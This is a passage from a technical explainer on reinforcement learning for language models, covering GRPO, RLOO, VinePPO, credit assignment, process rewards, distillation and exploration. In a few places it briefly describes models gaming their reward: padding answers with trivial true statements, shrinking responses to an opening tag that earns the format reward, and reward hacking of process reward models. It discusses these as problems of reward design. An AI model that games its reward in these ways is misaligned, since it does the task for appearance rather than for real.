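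Another difference comes from reusing responses. Generating text is expensive, so developers often take several gradient steps on one batch. After the first step, the responses come from a slightly outdated policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$. PPO corrects for this with the ratio $\rho_t = \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)/\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid s_t)$ and limits how much each token can gain from moving away from 1:

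$$\min\!\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big).$$

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest endpoint. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token with a positive advantage stops having any influence once its probability has risen by more than 20%.

For a whole response, the ratio is the product of the token ratios. If each of 200 tokens becomes 1% more likely, no token comes near the limit, but the response becomes 7.3 times as likely. Applying a 20% limit to whole responses would therefore clip almost all long ones. A newer algorithm, GSPO, avoids this by using the geometric mean of the token ratios, here 1.01, and applying the limit to the response as a unit. If one token out of 200 doubles in probability and the rest stay the same, the mean is only 1.003, so GSPO would not clip the response, although PPO would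 clip that token.

### PPO, RLOO and GRPO

Two popular algorithms don't use a critic. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) samples several responses to a prompt. The baseline for each response is the average reward of the others, and the whole response is treated as one action. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1, also compares responses to the same prompt, but keeps PPO's token-level clipping.

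| | PPO | RLOO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage | One per token | One per response | One per response |
| Baseline | Critic's value for the partial response | Average reward of the other responses | Average reward of the group |
| Scaling | None in the basic formula | None in the basic formula | Divides by the group's standard deviation |
| Clipping | Per token | None | Per token |
| KL penalty | Per token, in the reward | Usually per response, in the reward | Per token, directly in the objective; optional |

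For a group of $G$ responses with rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$, GRPO computes

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{S},$$

where $\bar{R}$ is the average reward in the group and $S$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose the model answers the primes prompt eight times and two of the answers are 77. The mean reward is 0.25. The standard deviation, if we divide by eight, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.75^2 + 6 \times 0.25^2}{8}} = \sqrt{0.1875} \approx 0.433.$$

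Each correct response therefore has an advantage of $0.75/0.433 \approx 1.73$, and each wrong one has $-0.25/0.433 \approx -0.58$. Every token in a response gets that response's advantage. The eight advantages sum to zero, and if all eight responses had failed, every advantage would have been zero.

RLOO would give $1 - 1/7 \approx 0.86$ to the correct responses and $0 - 2/7 \approx -0.29$ to the wrong ones. GRPO's values are in the same proportion but about twice as large. That factor depends on how hard the prompt is. It is 1.75 when four of the eight responses are correct and 2.65 when only one is, so GRPO gives relatively more weight to prompts the model nearly always fails or nearly always solves.

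GRPO then averages over the tokens in each response instead of adding them up. Each token in a correct response gets 1.73/50, or about 0.035, if the response has 50 tokens, and about 0.009 if it has 200. The same division favors longer wrong responses, because a token in a wrong response of 500 tokens gets a tenth of the penalty it would get in one of 50. All tokens within a response still get equal weight, but the result is no longer the slope of the average reward, because short responses count for more per token.

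Liu and colleagues describe an earlier finding that, among incorrect responses, this bias favours longer ones. A variant called Dr. GRPO removes the division by length and by the standard deviation. Samineni and colleagues attribute the growth in response length during training mainly to length scaling combined with equal credit for all tokens. DeepSeek's report instead links longer responses to more self-checking and reflection. In principle, both explanations could be true.

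Samineni and colleagues also argue that GRPO is a form of supervised fine-tuning. They leave out the KL penalty, assume that the probability ratios stay within the clipping range, and arrive at a weighted sum of log-probability terms. They also tested an alternative in which the model generates responses, a verifier sorts them, and the model trains on both the correct and the incorrect ones. This method performed about as well as GRPO on grade-school mathematics and on Countdown, a number puzzle. But ordinary supervised fine-tuning only makes its examples more likely, while this version also makes wrong responses less likely. A policy gradient is also a sum with positive and negative weights, so the equivalence is partly a matter of naming. The derivation confirms that GRPO doesn't estimate how promising a partial response is.

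### The case for treating the response as one action

*Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) argues that RLHF doesn't need most of PPO. The reward model scores only complete responses, and the transitions are deterministic, so the problem reduces to a prompt, one action (the whole response) and a final state. The paper also argues that the large, noisy updates that PPO's critic and clipping guard against are much less of a problem for pretrained models than for agents with random initial weights. A fine-tuned language model already concentrates its probability on a few plausible tokens at each step, so its updates should be less noisy.

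The experiments used summaries of Reddit posts (TL;DR) and Anthropic's helpful and harmless (HH) dialogue dataset, with models of about 7 billion parameters. Lowering $\lambda$ from 1 to 0, which makes PPO rely more on the critic, steadily reduced the reward. Clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and removing it did no harm.

The main comparison used GPT-4 to judge how often each model's responses beat reference responses from the dataset:

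| Method | Action | TL;DR, Pythia | HH, Pythia | HH, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Token | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| Policy gradient with a learned baseline | Token | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
| REINFORCE with a moving-average baseline | Response | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| RLOO, four responses per prompt | Response | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |

The two middle rows come closest to directly testing the action's size, and they differ by 0.3 to 3.0 percentage points. We would expect a small gap from the derivation above, because the baselines affect only the noise. Much of RLOO's lead must therefore come from comparing several responses to the same prompt. PPO's poor result on HH with Llama may be weak evidence about token-level training in general. PPO's responses in that run averaged 16.5 tokens, against 60.6 for RLOO, so the run may have gone wrong.

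Ahmadian and colleagues note that they did not check GPT-4's judgements against those of humans, study over-optimisation or test rewards for partial responses. Their results support conclusions only about RLHF with one score at the end of the response.

Later experiments by Liu and colleagues contradict the finding on clipping. They used mathematics problems to train a 7-billion-parameter model that handles images and text, with a rule-based reward and no penalty for moving away from the reference policy. Only about 1% of ratios hit the clipping limit, yet training went very differently with and without clipping. GRPO became unstable both with and without its standard clipping. A plain policy gradient, which uses no ratios, stayed numerically stable, but its responses shrank until some contained little more than an opening reasoning tag, which was enough to earn the format reward. Ahmadian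 and colleagues had kept a KL penalty, so clipping may be unnecessary only when something else limits how far the policy moves.

### The case for treating each token as an action

The argument of Rafailov and colleagues starts from direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Its original derivation treats a response as one action. They show that the same loss follows from the token-level MDP. Under a KL penalty, the best policy has the form

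$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = e^{(Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s))/\beta},$$

where $Q^*(s,a)$ is the best achievable future reward after token $a$, including the KL terms, and $V^*(s)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. A language model computes its probabilities in the same way. It gives every possible token a number, called a logit, then exponentiates the logits and divides by their sum. The logits can therefore serve as $Q^*$, and any language model is the best policy for some token-level reward, though not necessarily a sensible one.

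Comparing the trained policy with the reference policy then gives an implicit reward for every token:

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} = r(s_t, a_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t).$$

When we add this up over a response, all the $V^*$ terms cancel except the one for the prompt. Two responses to the same prompt share that term, so it also cancels when we compare them with the Bradley–Terry model, which leaves the DPO loss.

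The cancellation also limits what DPO can learn about individual tokens. Adding the change in some function of the state to each token's reward can move credit from one token to another. If that function is zero at the end of every response, preferences between complete responses stay the same, so preference data alone cannot determine which token deserves the credit. The trained network may still learn a useful way to assign credit, since it has to generalise across many texts that share phrases.

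Rafailov and colleagues looked for signs of this in a model with 2.8 billion parameters, trained on Reddit summaries. They took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 and the position from entry level to management. The implicit rewards differed markedly at the changed tokens and stayed similar elsewhere. This is a qualitative result from a few examples, and the researchers call for larger studies.

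They also tested beam search, which keeps several likely partial responses at each step instead of one. Keeping five raised the win rate by 10–15% on 256 test prompts, with GPT-4 as the judge. Keeping more made the summaries much longer and lowered the win rate, which they interpreted as a sign of over-optimisation.

*DPO Meets PPO* (Zhong, Shan et al., 2024) gives a theoretical reason to prefer a token-level description. With $A$ possible tokens and $H$ positions, there are $A^H$ responses, and a learner that sees only total scores may have to try them all. A learner that sees a score for each token needs at most $A^{\xi+1}$ tries, if the model that defines the scores gives the best response a probability of at least $A^{-\xi}$. With 10 tokens, five positions and $\xi = 1$, that is 100 tries instead of as many as 100,000. But the learner with token scores receives more information, so the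 result favours richer feedback. It does not show that a token-level description helps when the only feedback is one final score.

Their experiment comes closer to answering that question. Starting from a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, they used a DPO model's implicit rewards as token rewards for PPO. The win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a length-corrected test of general answers, was 27.0%, against 19.5% for ordinary PPO. It was 27.5% in a control run, where they adjusted the last token's reward so that each response's total equalled the score from an ordinary reward model. When they instead moved all the DPO reward to the last token, the win rate fell to 21.1%, so most of the gain came from spreading the reward over the tokens. Spreading it this way does not change which policy is best, but it can help a learner with an imperfect critic and limited samples. Their method matched PPO's performance with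 about one eighth of the data.

### What a missing environment removes and permits

In both descriptions, there is no environment beyond the text, which removes several difficulties of classical RL. The model does not have to learn unknown dynamics. The same tokens always produce the same text, so if the verifier or reward model is also deterministic, the only randomness comes from the model's own sampling. A robot, by contrast, can make the same movement twice and get different results. A bad answer also does not leave the model in a worse position for the next prompt, whereas a bad push leaves the cart in a worse position for the next push. Some of these difficulties return when the model uses tools or talks with a user.

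A language model can also restart from any partial response if it is given that text again. Standard test environments, such as those in Gymnasium, allow a restart only from the beginning. Chess and Go programs can return to any position, and AlphaGo used this to play out possible continuations.

Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) use restarts to replace PPO's critic in *VinePPO*. They first tested critics on mathematical reasoning and found that the critics barely beat random guessing at ranking alternative next steps. This may explain why algorithms without a critic do so well. A poor critic removes the main benefit of the token-level description.

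VinePPO estimates the value of a partial response by sampling several continuations and averaging their rewards. If 9 out of 10 continuations from the correct list of primes reach 77, the estimated value is 0.9, with a standard error of about 0.09. The advantage of a step is the estimated value after it minus the estimated value before it. VinePPO saves computation by giving all tokens in a reasoning step the same advantage.

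Kazemnejad and colleagues tested models with 1.1 billion and 7 billion parameters on grade-school and competition mathematics. VinePPO outperformed PPO, RLOO and GRPO when each method trained on the same number of responses per question. That number didn't include VinePPO's extra continuations, which made each training round slower, but VinePPO still reached the other methods' best accuracy in as little as a third of the time. These results qualify the conclusion of Ahmadian and colleagues, because they show that partial responses can be worth evaluating in long reasoning tasks, even with one final reward, if the estimates are accurate enough.

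*From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a review of credit assignment methods, cautions that giving a model the text again may not reproduce its exact internal state, because the original run had stored intermediate computations. The estimate is therefore unbiased only for the restart procedure used. The number of extra continuations also grows with the length of the response.

Restarting only where it is likely to help takes less computation. In *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026), the model identifies the first wrong step in its response, returns to the text just before it and generates several new continuations. Since these attempts share the same beginning, differences in their rewards must come from what the model wrote after the restart. The paper reports better results than GRPO without human labels for individual steps, but the method depends on how well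 the model finds its own mistakes.

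## When does the reward arrive, and what is lost when it comes only at the end?

Evaluating partial responses is worth the effort because a verifier or reward model usually gives a single score, after the last token. People often call such a reward "sparse", a word that conflates three properties: how often a reward arrives, how long after the decisive action it arrives, and how much information it carries.

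In CartPole, the agent earns +1 at every step, whether its last push was good or bad, so the reward doesn't help it tell them apart. The agent gets useful feedback only when the pole falls and the rewards stop, perhaps 15 steps after the push that caused the fall.

By contrast, AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, received a reward only at the end of each game, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Rewards that come only at the end are therefore not unique to language models. But AlphaZero also searched through possible continuations before each move, and training distilled the results of the search into the policy, as Kazemnejad and colleagues note. Each move therefore had its own training target, although only the result of the game counted as reward.

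| | Rewards per episode | Delay after a decisive action | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | One per step | Often several steps | When the pole falls |
| Go, with AlphaZero | One | Up to a few hundred moves | Win or loss |
| RLHF | Usually one | Up to the whole response | Estimated human preference |
| RLVR | Usually one | Up to the whole response | Pass or fail |

### Credit assignment

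Credit assignment, or working out which actions were responsible for a result, gets harder as responses get longer. According to *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a response to a grade-school mathematics problem takes about 500 tokens, and one to a hard competition problem takes 10,000 to 30,000 or more. DeepSeek-R1 averages about 23,000 tokens on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and a verifier returns one verdict for each whole response.

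GRPO and RLOO give every token in a response the same credit. For a plain policy gradient, the average update is still correct. Suppose the model writes the word "so" equally often in right and wrong answers to the primes prompt. The word gets positive credit in some responses and negative credit in others, and these cancel out over many responses. But equal credit makes the updates noisier, so the model needs more responses to learn the same thing.

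*OPPO* (2026), a paper on token-level credit, defines a token's ideal credit as the change it causes in the chance of success. These changes add up to the advantage of the whole response, so assigning credit only means dividing that advantage among the tokens.

Responsibility for the outcome is probably divided very unevenly among the tokens of a response. When Kazemnejad and colleagues estimated the chance of success after each step of a set of mathematics solutions, most steps hardly changed it. *Not only where, But when* (2026) cites several analyses in which a small fraction of tokens dominates the weight updates in RL. These findings suggest that when every token receives equal credit, much of that credit goes to tokens that made little or no difference.

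### Why language-model training rarely discounts

A discount factor is a crude form of credit assignment, because it gives more credit to actions shortly before the reward. This makes some sense in CartPole, where the fatal push usually comes shortly before the fall. In a long response, the decisive step may come near the beginning. With $\gamma = 0.99$ per token, a reward 1,000 tokens away shrinks to

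$$0.99^{1000} \approx 0.00004,$$

so the early tokens would get practically no credit.

Discounting would also change what the model is trained to do. With a discount factor of 0.99 per token, a reward of 1 is worth 0.61 from 50 tokens away and 0.13 from 200 tokens away. A 50-token answer that is right a quarter of the time would then be worth 0.15 on average, more than a 200-token answer that is always right.

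A discount factor much closer to 1 would reduce both problems. It would have to be about 0.99997 to keep half of the reward over 23,000 tokens. But a response has a length limit, so the sum of rewards is finite even without discounting, and developers usually set $\gamma$ to 1, as Kazemnejad and colleagues do.

### How much information a pass or fail mark carries

Information theory measures how much an observation reduces uncertainty. If a response passes with probability $p$, the result carries on average

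$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. This is highest at $p = 0.5$, where it equals exactly one bit. If the model answers 77 a quarter of the time, as in the earlier examples, each verdict carries 0.81 bits. At a pass rate of 1%, it carries 0.08 bits, because the developer could have guessed the result almost every time. A CartPole episode can carry more, since it can end at up to 500 different steps, but even that is at most 9 bits.

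If each of R1-Zero's 5.3 million training responses received a pass or fail mark for accuracy, the marks together carried at most 0.67 megabytes of information, less than most phone photos. Yet the model's behaviour changed greatly. A small amount of information can have such a large effect when it selects among things the model can already do.

A labeller's comparison between two responses carries at most one bit of information, as does a pass or fail mark. A reward model's score looks more informative because it is a decimal number, but everything it reflects about the labellers' preferences was learned from these comparisons.

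### Is learning from outcomes harder in principle?

A student guesses every answer on a test with 20 yes-or-no questions. If the teacher marks each question, one attempt reveals all the right answers. If the teacher gives only the total score, the student needs more attempts but can still work them out. For example, attempts with the right answer to question 7 score one point more on average than the others, and after 400 attempts this difference is more than four times its standard error. If the teacher says only whether all 20 answers are right, the student passes about once in a million attempts.

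The total score resembles the setting that Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, analyse. They consider a fixed dataset in which each trajectory of $H$ steps comes with the sum of its step rewards. A learner can fit a reward for each step so that the sums match. If $\hat{r}$ is the fitted reward, $n$ the number of trajectories, $|\mathcal{R}|$ the number of reward functions under consideration and $\delta$ the accepted probability of failure, then the error in the estimated return of a policy $\pi$ is at most about

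$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

$C$ measures how well the data covers the policy's behaviour. It is the largest ratio of how often the policy takes an action in a state to how often the data contains it there. Methods that observe the reward at every step depend on the same coefficient. Jia and colleagues conclude that outcome feedback needs more data by a factor that grows only polynomially with the number of steps, and that any gap in practice probably comes from the algorithms.

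This result is weaker for language models. If the state in the test is just the question number, $C = 2$, because the guessing student answers correctly half the time. If the state includes all earlier answers, as it does in text, $C$ is about a million for a policy that answers everything correctly. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that in the token-level description the coefficient essentially covers whole trajectories. The comparison with step feedback still holds, but both guarantees may be too weak to be useful unless the trained policy stays close to the one that produced the data.

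Rewarding only the outcome can also make learning harder when the learner has to collect its own data. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) shows that learning from outcome rewards is feasible in this setting under certain conditions on coverage and on the functions the learner uses. But it also constructs a task with only two steps and known transitions in which the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with the number of features that determine the reward. With a reward at each step, the number of attempts grows roughly with the square of the number of features.

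*The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) studies tasks that resemble the all-or-nothing test, where every step must be right. If each step is right 99% of the time, a 100-step solution has 99 correct steps on average, but only 37% of solutions are entirely correct. The model also assumes that each later step blurs the difference between a good and a bad earlier one, so the signal about a step fades exponentially with its distance from the end. In the paper's example of a semiconductor production line, 10,000 final tests are enough to judge steps up to about 47 stages before the end. Doubling the number of tests would add only about four stages, because the range grows with the logarithm of the sample size. An intermediate check resets the decay.

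Emadi attributes the poor critics that Kazemnejad and colleagues found to this decay, but their measurements only partly support him. The error of PPO's critic grew as the reasoning went on, although the signal should be strongest near the end. Kazemnejad and colleagues suspect that the critic had memorised typical openings and could not generalise to the more varied later steps. The amount of blurring also depends on the problem. In one of their examples, the model always reached the right answer once it had taken a particular step.

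A pretrained model also has better odds than a guessing student. If it gets each of the 20 answers right 97% of the time, it passes the all-or-nothing test in 54% of attempts. Outcome rewards can then be informative even though the worst case is exponential.

### Scoring each step

The most direct way to get earlier feedback is a process reward model, a network that scores each step of a partial solution. In the primes example, it could give the correct list a high score and the faulty addition after it a low one.

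*Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) is an influential comparison that favours labelling each step. The researchers sampled between 1 and 200 solutions per problem from a small language model. They trained separate reward models on three kinds of labels: step labels from a larger process reward model, verdicts on whole solutions from the same larger model, and checks of the final answer. Each reward model was tested on picking the best of 500 solutions to a problem. The one trained on step labels did significantly better than the other two at every amount of training data tested.

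The verdicts on whole solutions also worked noticeably better than checks of the final answer, partly because final-answer checks accept solutions that reach the right answer by wrong reasoning. This is a particular problem in this dataset, according to the paper. Part of the apparent advantage of step labels over answer checks may therefore come from more accurate judgments. The experiment also tested only how well each method selects among finished solutions. In RL, the policy changes in response to the reward model and may find solutions that the reward model scores wrongly.

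DeepSeek tried process reward models early in the development of R1 and gave them up. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that, in general reasoning, it is hard to define a step and to determine whether an intermediate step is correct. Reward hacking and the resources needed for retraining were also problems, as they were for neural reward models in general. DeepSeek found process reward models useful for ranking finished answers, which agrees with *Let's Verify Step by Step*, but in large-scale RL the benefit did not justify the extra computation. The paper describes one company's experience and gives no figures for comparison.

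AlphaZero's approach did not carry over easily to language models either. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs how several research projects developed, describes DeepSeek's attempt at tree search over tokens. One obstacle was that the value model guiding the search was hard to train, so the language model could not keep improving through search.

Outcome rewards can sometimes teach a model to judge steps without step labels. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a model that reasons about a solution and then predicts whether the solution is correct. Accurate predictions show that the model's reasoning contains information about the individual steps, provided that the model cannot guess the result from superficial features and that the result depends closely on the steps. The second condition fails for the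 response that reaches 77 from a wrong list of primes.

### Estimating values from continuations

VinePPO (Kazemnejad et al.) needs no step labels because it estimates each step's credit from sampled continuations, nine per step in the standard setting. With nine samples, the standard error of a step's credit can be as high as 0.24. Most steps hardly change the chance of success, so the noise in a single estimate is often larger than the step's effect.

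VinePPO works despite the errors in its value estimates because they are random and average out over many responses. To compare it with PPO's critic, the researchers estimated the true values from 256 continuations per step. The critic came within 0.05 of these values at most 65% of the time, compared with 70–90% for VinePPO. The critic's errors were also systematic. It often rated hopeless partial solutions as promising, and vice versa.

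The 1.1-billion-parameter model's accuracy improved as the number of continuations rose from one to three and then nine. A VinePPO round took up to five times as long as a PPO round for this model and up to twice as long for the 7-billion-parameter one. VinePPO still saved time overall, because it reached PPO's best accuracy in 9 times fewer steps for the smaller model and 2.8 times fewer for the larger one.

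These solutions were fairly short. With nine continuations for each of ten steps, every response the model trains on requires 90 extra partial responses. A 200-step solution would require 1,800, many of them thousands of tokens long, so it is unclear whether the time savings would carry over to reasoning as long as R1's.

### Spreading one score over the tokens

Another option, which takes almost no extra computation, is to divide an existing score among the tokens of the response. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses the reward model's last-layer attention weights, which determine how much each token contributes to the network's internal state when it computes the score. The method rescales these weights to add up to 1 over the response, then multiplies each by the score to get that token's reward. If the score is 5 and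 a token has a weight of 0.2, that token gets a reward of 1.

They compared this method with ordinary RLHF and with an even split of the score over all tokens. The figures are average rewards during training, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Task and model | Reward at the end | Even split | Attention weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews, GPT-2 | 7.21 ± 0.39 | 6.60 ± 0.19 | 8.32 ± 0.16 |
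| Summaries, GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 9.03 ± 0.13 | 9.03 ± 0.15 | 9.18 ± 0.17 |
| Dialogue, OpenLLaMA (7 billion parameters) | 5.78 ± 0.14 | 6.44 ± 0.06 | 6.55 ± 0.04 |

Attention weights clearly helped with film reviews, where the model reached the best reward of ordinary RLHF in less than half the steps. With summaries, the intervals overlap. In dialogue, the even split achieved 86% of the improvement without any information about which tokens mattered, so most of the gain there probably came from easier optimisation. Chan and colleagues found that the critic's error was much lower with attention-based rewards. When they made the model write longer film reviews, ordinary RLHF became unstable but the methods with token rewards did not. They did not tune the settings extensively, so ordinary RLHF might do better with more tuning.

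The dialogue model trained with attention weights also won 69% of comparisons with the ordinary RLHF model on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general answers scored here by a GPT-4-style automatic judge. This provides a separate check, because the rewards in the table come from the same reward models used to train the policies.

Without discounting, dividing the score doesn't change the total reward of each response, so the best policy stays the same. But the method divides the score only after the response is complete, and this can distort the updates. In PPO, a token gets credit only for rewards that arrive with it or after it. If a 50-token response to the primes prompt ends with "77" and the reward of 1 is split evenly, the last token gets a return of only 0.02, even if it decided the result. Chan and colleagues point out another limitation, which is that attention weights are never negative,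 so a good and a bad passage in the same response get rewards with the same sign.

Credit is easier to assign when the reward has several parts. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) observes that a verifier usually evaluates only a small part of a response, while standard methods apply the resulting reward to every token. In its database example, the proposed method assigns the reward for correct formatting to the tags and the reward for running successfully to the query. The method needs no extra model, labels or generated responses. *AnchorCredit* (2026) likewise assigns feedback on each component of a structured answer to the text that contains it. This approach works less well for a chain of reasoning, where any earlier step may have caused a wrong final answer.

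### A teacher that scores every token

On-policy distillation gets feedback from another model. In ordinary distillation, a student model imitates text that a teacher model has written. In the on-policy version, the student writes the response and the teacher evaluates each token. A simple form of the token reward is

$$r_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

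This has the same form as the KL penalty, except that the teacher replaces the reference policy. On average, the reward is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and negative otherwise.

The response that wrongly counts 15 as a prime still earns the full reward for answering 77. If the student gave "15" a probability of 0.3 at that point and the teacher gives it 0.01, the token reward is −3.4, which penalizes the mistake at the token where it occurs. If, elsewhere, the student gave the correct "13" a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gives it 0.95, the reward is +0.46.

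The specialist models in the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) act as teachers in this way. Developers differ in how much of the teacher's output they use. *Motif 3* (2026) uses only the teacher's probability for the token the student chose, while *M3OPD-Reasoner* (2026) uses the teacher's most likely tokens at each position. According to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026), DeepSeek-V4 compares probabilities across the entire vocabulary. The student is therefore compared with the teacher on every possible token at each position, rather than receiving a single pass or fail mark for the complete response.

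This also reduces how many responses the developer needs for each prompt. GRPO has to compare several responses, but *Motif 3* generates only one because the teacher's probabilities already provide a comparison for every token.

If the teachers learned from outcome rewards, credit assignment was a problem in their training, and any flawed behaviour they learned can pass to the student. A teacher can also give misleading feedback on student text unlike anything it would produce. *M3OPD-Reasoner* excludes responses that reach the limit of 16,384 tokens without finishing, because the teacher's feedback on them would train the student towards text that no complete answer contains.

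Imitation also limits how far the student can surpass its teachers. MiMo-V2.5, a later model that also handles images, therefore adds an advantage based on the final outcome to the teacher-based advantage, according to *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026). *SMOPD* (2026) also combines the two signals, using the outcome to determine whether a response should become more or less likely and the teachers to guide individual tokens. Motif 3's training, however, left verifier rewards out of this stage.

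### The price of a finer reward

A process reward can reinforce the wrong behaviour even if every step is judged correctly. Suppose a model earns 1 point for the right answer and 0.1 for each true statement. It could write "2 + 3 = 5", "3 + 2 = 5" and other trivial variations. Twenty such statements would earn 2 points, twice as much as the right answer.

Rewarding each step by how much it changes the chance of success avoids this problem. A true but useless statement doesn't change that chance, so it earns nothing. Jia and colleagues prove more generally that the advantage function of any policy can serve as a process reward without changing which policy is best. They also show that rewarding the value itself, $Q(s,a)$, can fail. A model that spends ten steps in a position with a 0.9 chance of success would collect 9 points, even if it never finished the problem.

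*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) states that the sum of future step rewards must never rank an action that harms the final outcome as high as or higher than one that doesn't. The individual step rewards can otherwise take almost any form. But a developer has to estimate them, and the estimates may get the ranking wrong.

| Method | Extra cost | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|
| Process reward model | Step labels and another network | Repeatable mistakes that the policy can exploit |
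| PPO's critic | Another network, trained alongside the policy | Biased estimates, especially late in the reasoning |
| VinePPO | Many extra continuations | Random error that averages out |
| Attention weights | Very little | Weights that don't reflect what caused the score |
| On-policy distillation | One or more trained teachers | The teacher's own mistakes, and unfamiliar text |

An error matters more if it repeats. If an estimate from nine continuations happens to overrate a step, an estimate from the next nine probably will not. But a process reward model that overrates a certain phrase does so every time, and training makes the phrase more common. *Learning from Own Solutions* (2026) notes that process reward models need large-scale annotation and remain vulnerable to reward hacking, while continuations require more computation.

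Errors that only misplace credit are less dangerous than errors that raise the total reward. PPO's critic can credit the wrong step, but the verifier still sets the total reward for the response. A process reward model whose scores are simply added to the outcome reward can give a wrong response a higher total reward than a right one.

Even a careful developer may not notice that the estimates are poor. Kazemnejad and colleagues checked their critics with explained variance, a standard measure of how well predictions follow actual returns, and found values between 0.7 and 0.9, which suggested that the critics had trained well. They found the weakness only when they generated hundreds of continuations from the same points and compared the results. *From Reasoning to Agentic* recommends this kind of check for critics, process reward models and model judges, because each only predicts what a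 step contributed.

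## Why is exploration less of an obstacle for a pretrained model, and when does it return?

Credit assignment presupposes that some attempts succeed. In classical RL, reaching the first success is often the hardest part.

Suppose a lock has two buttons and opens after 20 correct presses in a row. A wrong press resets it, and the agent gets a reward of 1 for opening it and 0 otherwise. An agent that presses at random opens it with probability $2^{-20}$, about once in a million tries. Until it first opens the lock, every reward and every policy-gradient update is 0, so the agent doesn't improve.

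If the lock has a display that shows how many presses in a row were correct, an agent can remember which button worked at each stage, repeat those presses and then test a new one. It fails at most once per stage, so it opens the lock within 21 tries. This kind of deliberate exploration works only if the state shows progress and the agent uses that information.

The Atari game Montezuma's Revenge is the best-known practical example. In the first room, the player earns no points until they have climbed down ladders and jumped over a rolling skull to reach a key worth 100 points. In *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih et al., 2015), DeepMind's deep Q-network scored 0 on this game, while a professional human tester averaged 4,367. On Breakout, where points come quickly, the same algorithm scored 401 and the tester scored 32. Ecoffet and colleagues later averaged more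 than 43,000 points on Montezuma's Revenge with Go-Explore, a 2019 method that stores the situations it has reached, returns to them and explores from there.

### One step with an enormous number of choices

Describing a response as a single action removes the sequence of states, which may seem to remove the exploration problem too. An agent that chooses among ten advertisements can simply try each of them often enough. But with 100,000 possible tokens and 100 positions, there are

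$$(10^5)^{100} = 10^{500}$$

possible responses. The lock shows on a smaller scale why the one-step form doesn't help. As a bandit problem, it has about a million actions, the possible sequences of 20 presses, and only one of them earns a reward. A random agent needs as many tries as before, and an agent that could have used the display no longer can.

Pretraining makes correct solutions much more likely to be sampled. A model that picks tokens uniformly at random has a probability of $10^{-500}$ of producing any particular 100-token solution. If a pretrained model gives each token of that solution a probability of 0.95, the probability of the whole solution is $0.95^{100} \approx 0.006$. Many other wordings are also correct, and their probabilities add up, so a total success rate like the 0.25 in the primes example is quite possible.

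Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, name the vast action space and the pretrained starting point as the two key differences between RLVR and classical RL. They say pretraining makes rewards reachable but also keeps sampling close to what the model already tends to write. Lambert, in *The Rise of Reasoning Models*, reports that RL for reasoning seems to have become viable only with base models from about 2024 onwards.

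### Coverage

Theorists measure this help with coverage, the ratio that Jia and colleagues used to compare a policy with a fixed dataset. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, compare the best policy with the starting model instead:

$$C_{\text{cov}} = \max_{x,\,y} \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

where $\pi^*$ is the best policy under the KL-regularised objective. If the KL penalty is negligible, the best policy drops the wrong responses and keeps the correct ones in their old proportions. The ratio for a correct response is then 1 divided by the success rate, which gives 4 for the primes prompt and 1,000 for a prompt with a success rate of 0.001. A smaller coefficient therefore means better coverage. Informally, it is the number of responses a developer has to sample before a good one turns up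 by chance.

PPO and online DPO explore passively, sampling from the current policy with no mechanism that favours informative responses. For online DPO, the number of responses that need a reward grows at least in proportion to $C_{\text{cov}}$, up to a limit of $e^{R_{\max}/\beta}$ set by the KL penalty. The limit is about 22,000 for a maximum reward of 1 and $\beta = 0.1$. Beyond it, the KL penalty for making a rare response common exceeds the reward gained.

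The XPO algorithm adds a bonus for exploration and needs far fewer rewards, even when coverage is poor. But Foster and colleagues prove that the number of responses any algorithm in their framework must generate grows at least with $C_{\text{cov}}$, up to the same limit, even if the algorithm receives rewards for only a few of them. Better exploration can therefore reduce the need for human labels or slow proof checks, but it can't replace a good starting model. Their SpannerSampling algorithm uses the starting model to narrow the search and is efficient in both rewards and computation when coverage is good.

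They also find that restarting from partial responses can do better. Under additional assumptions, the running time then depends on the coverage of single tokens instead of whole responses, which would reduce the coefficient for the lock from about a million to 2. These proofs assume a simplified model, comparable to a network in which only the last layer can change, so they indicate what matters but don't predict how much compute a real training run needs.

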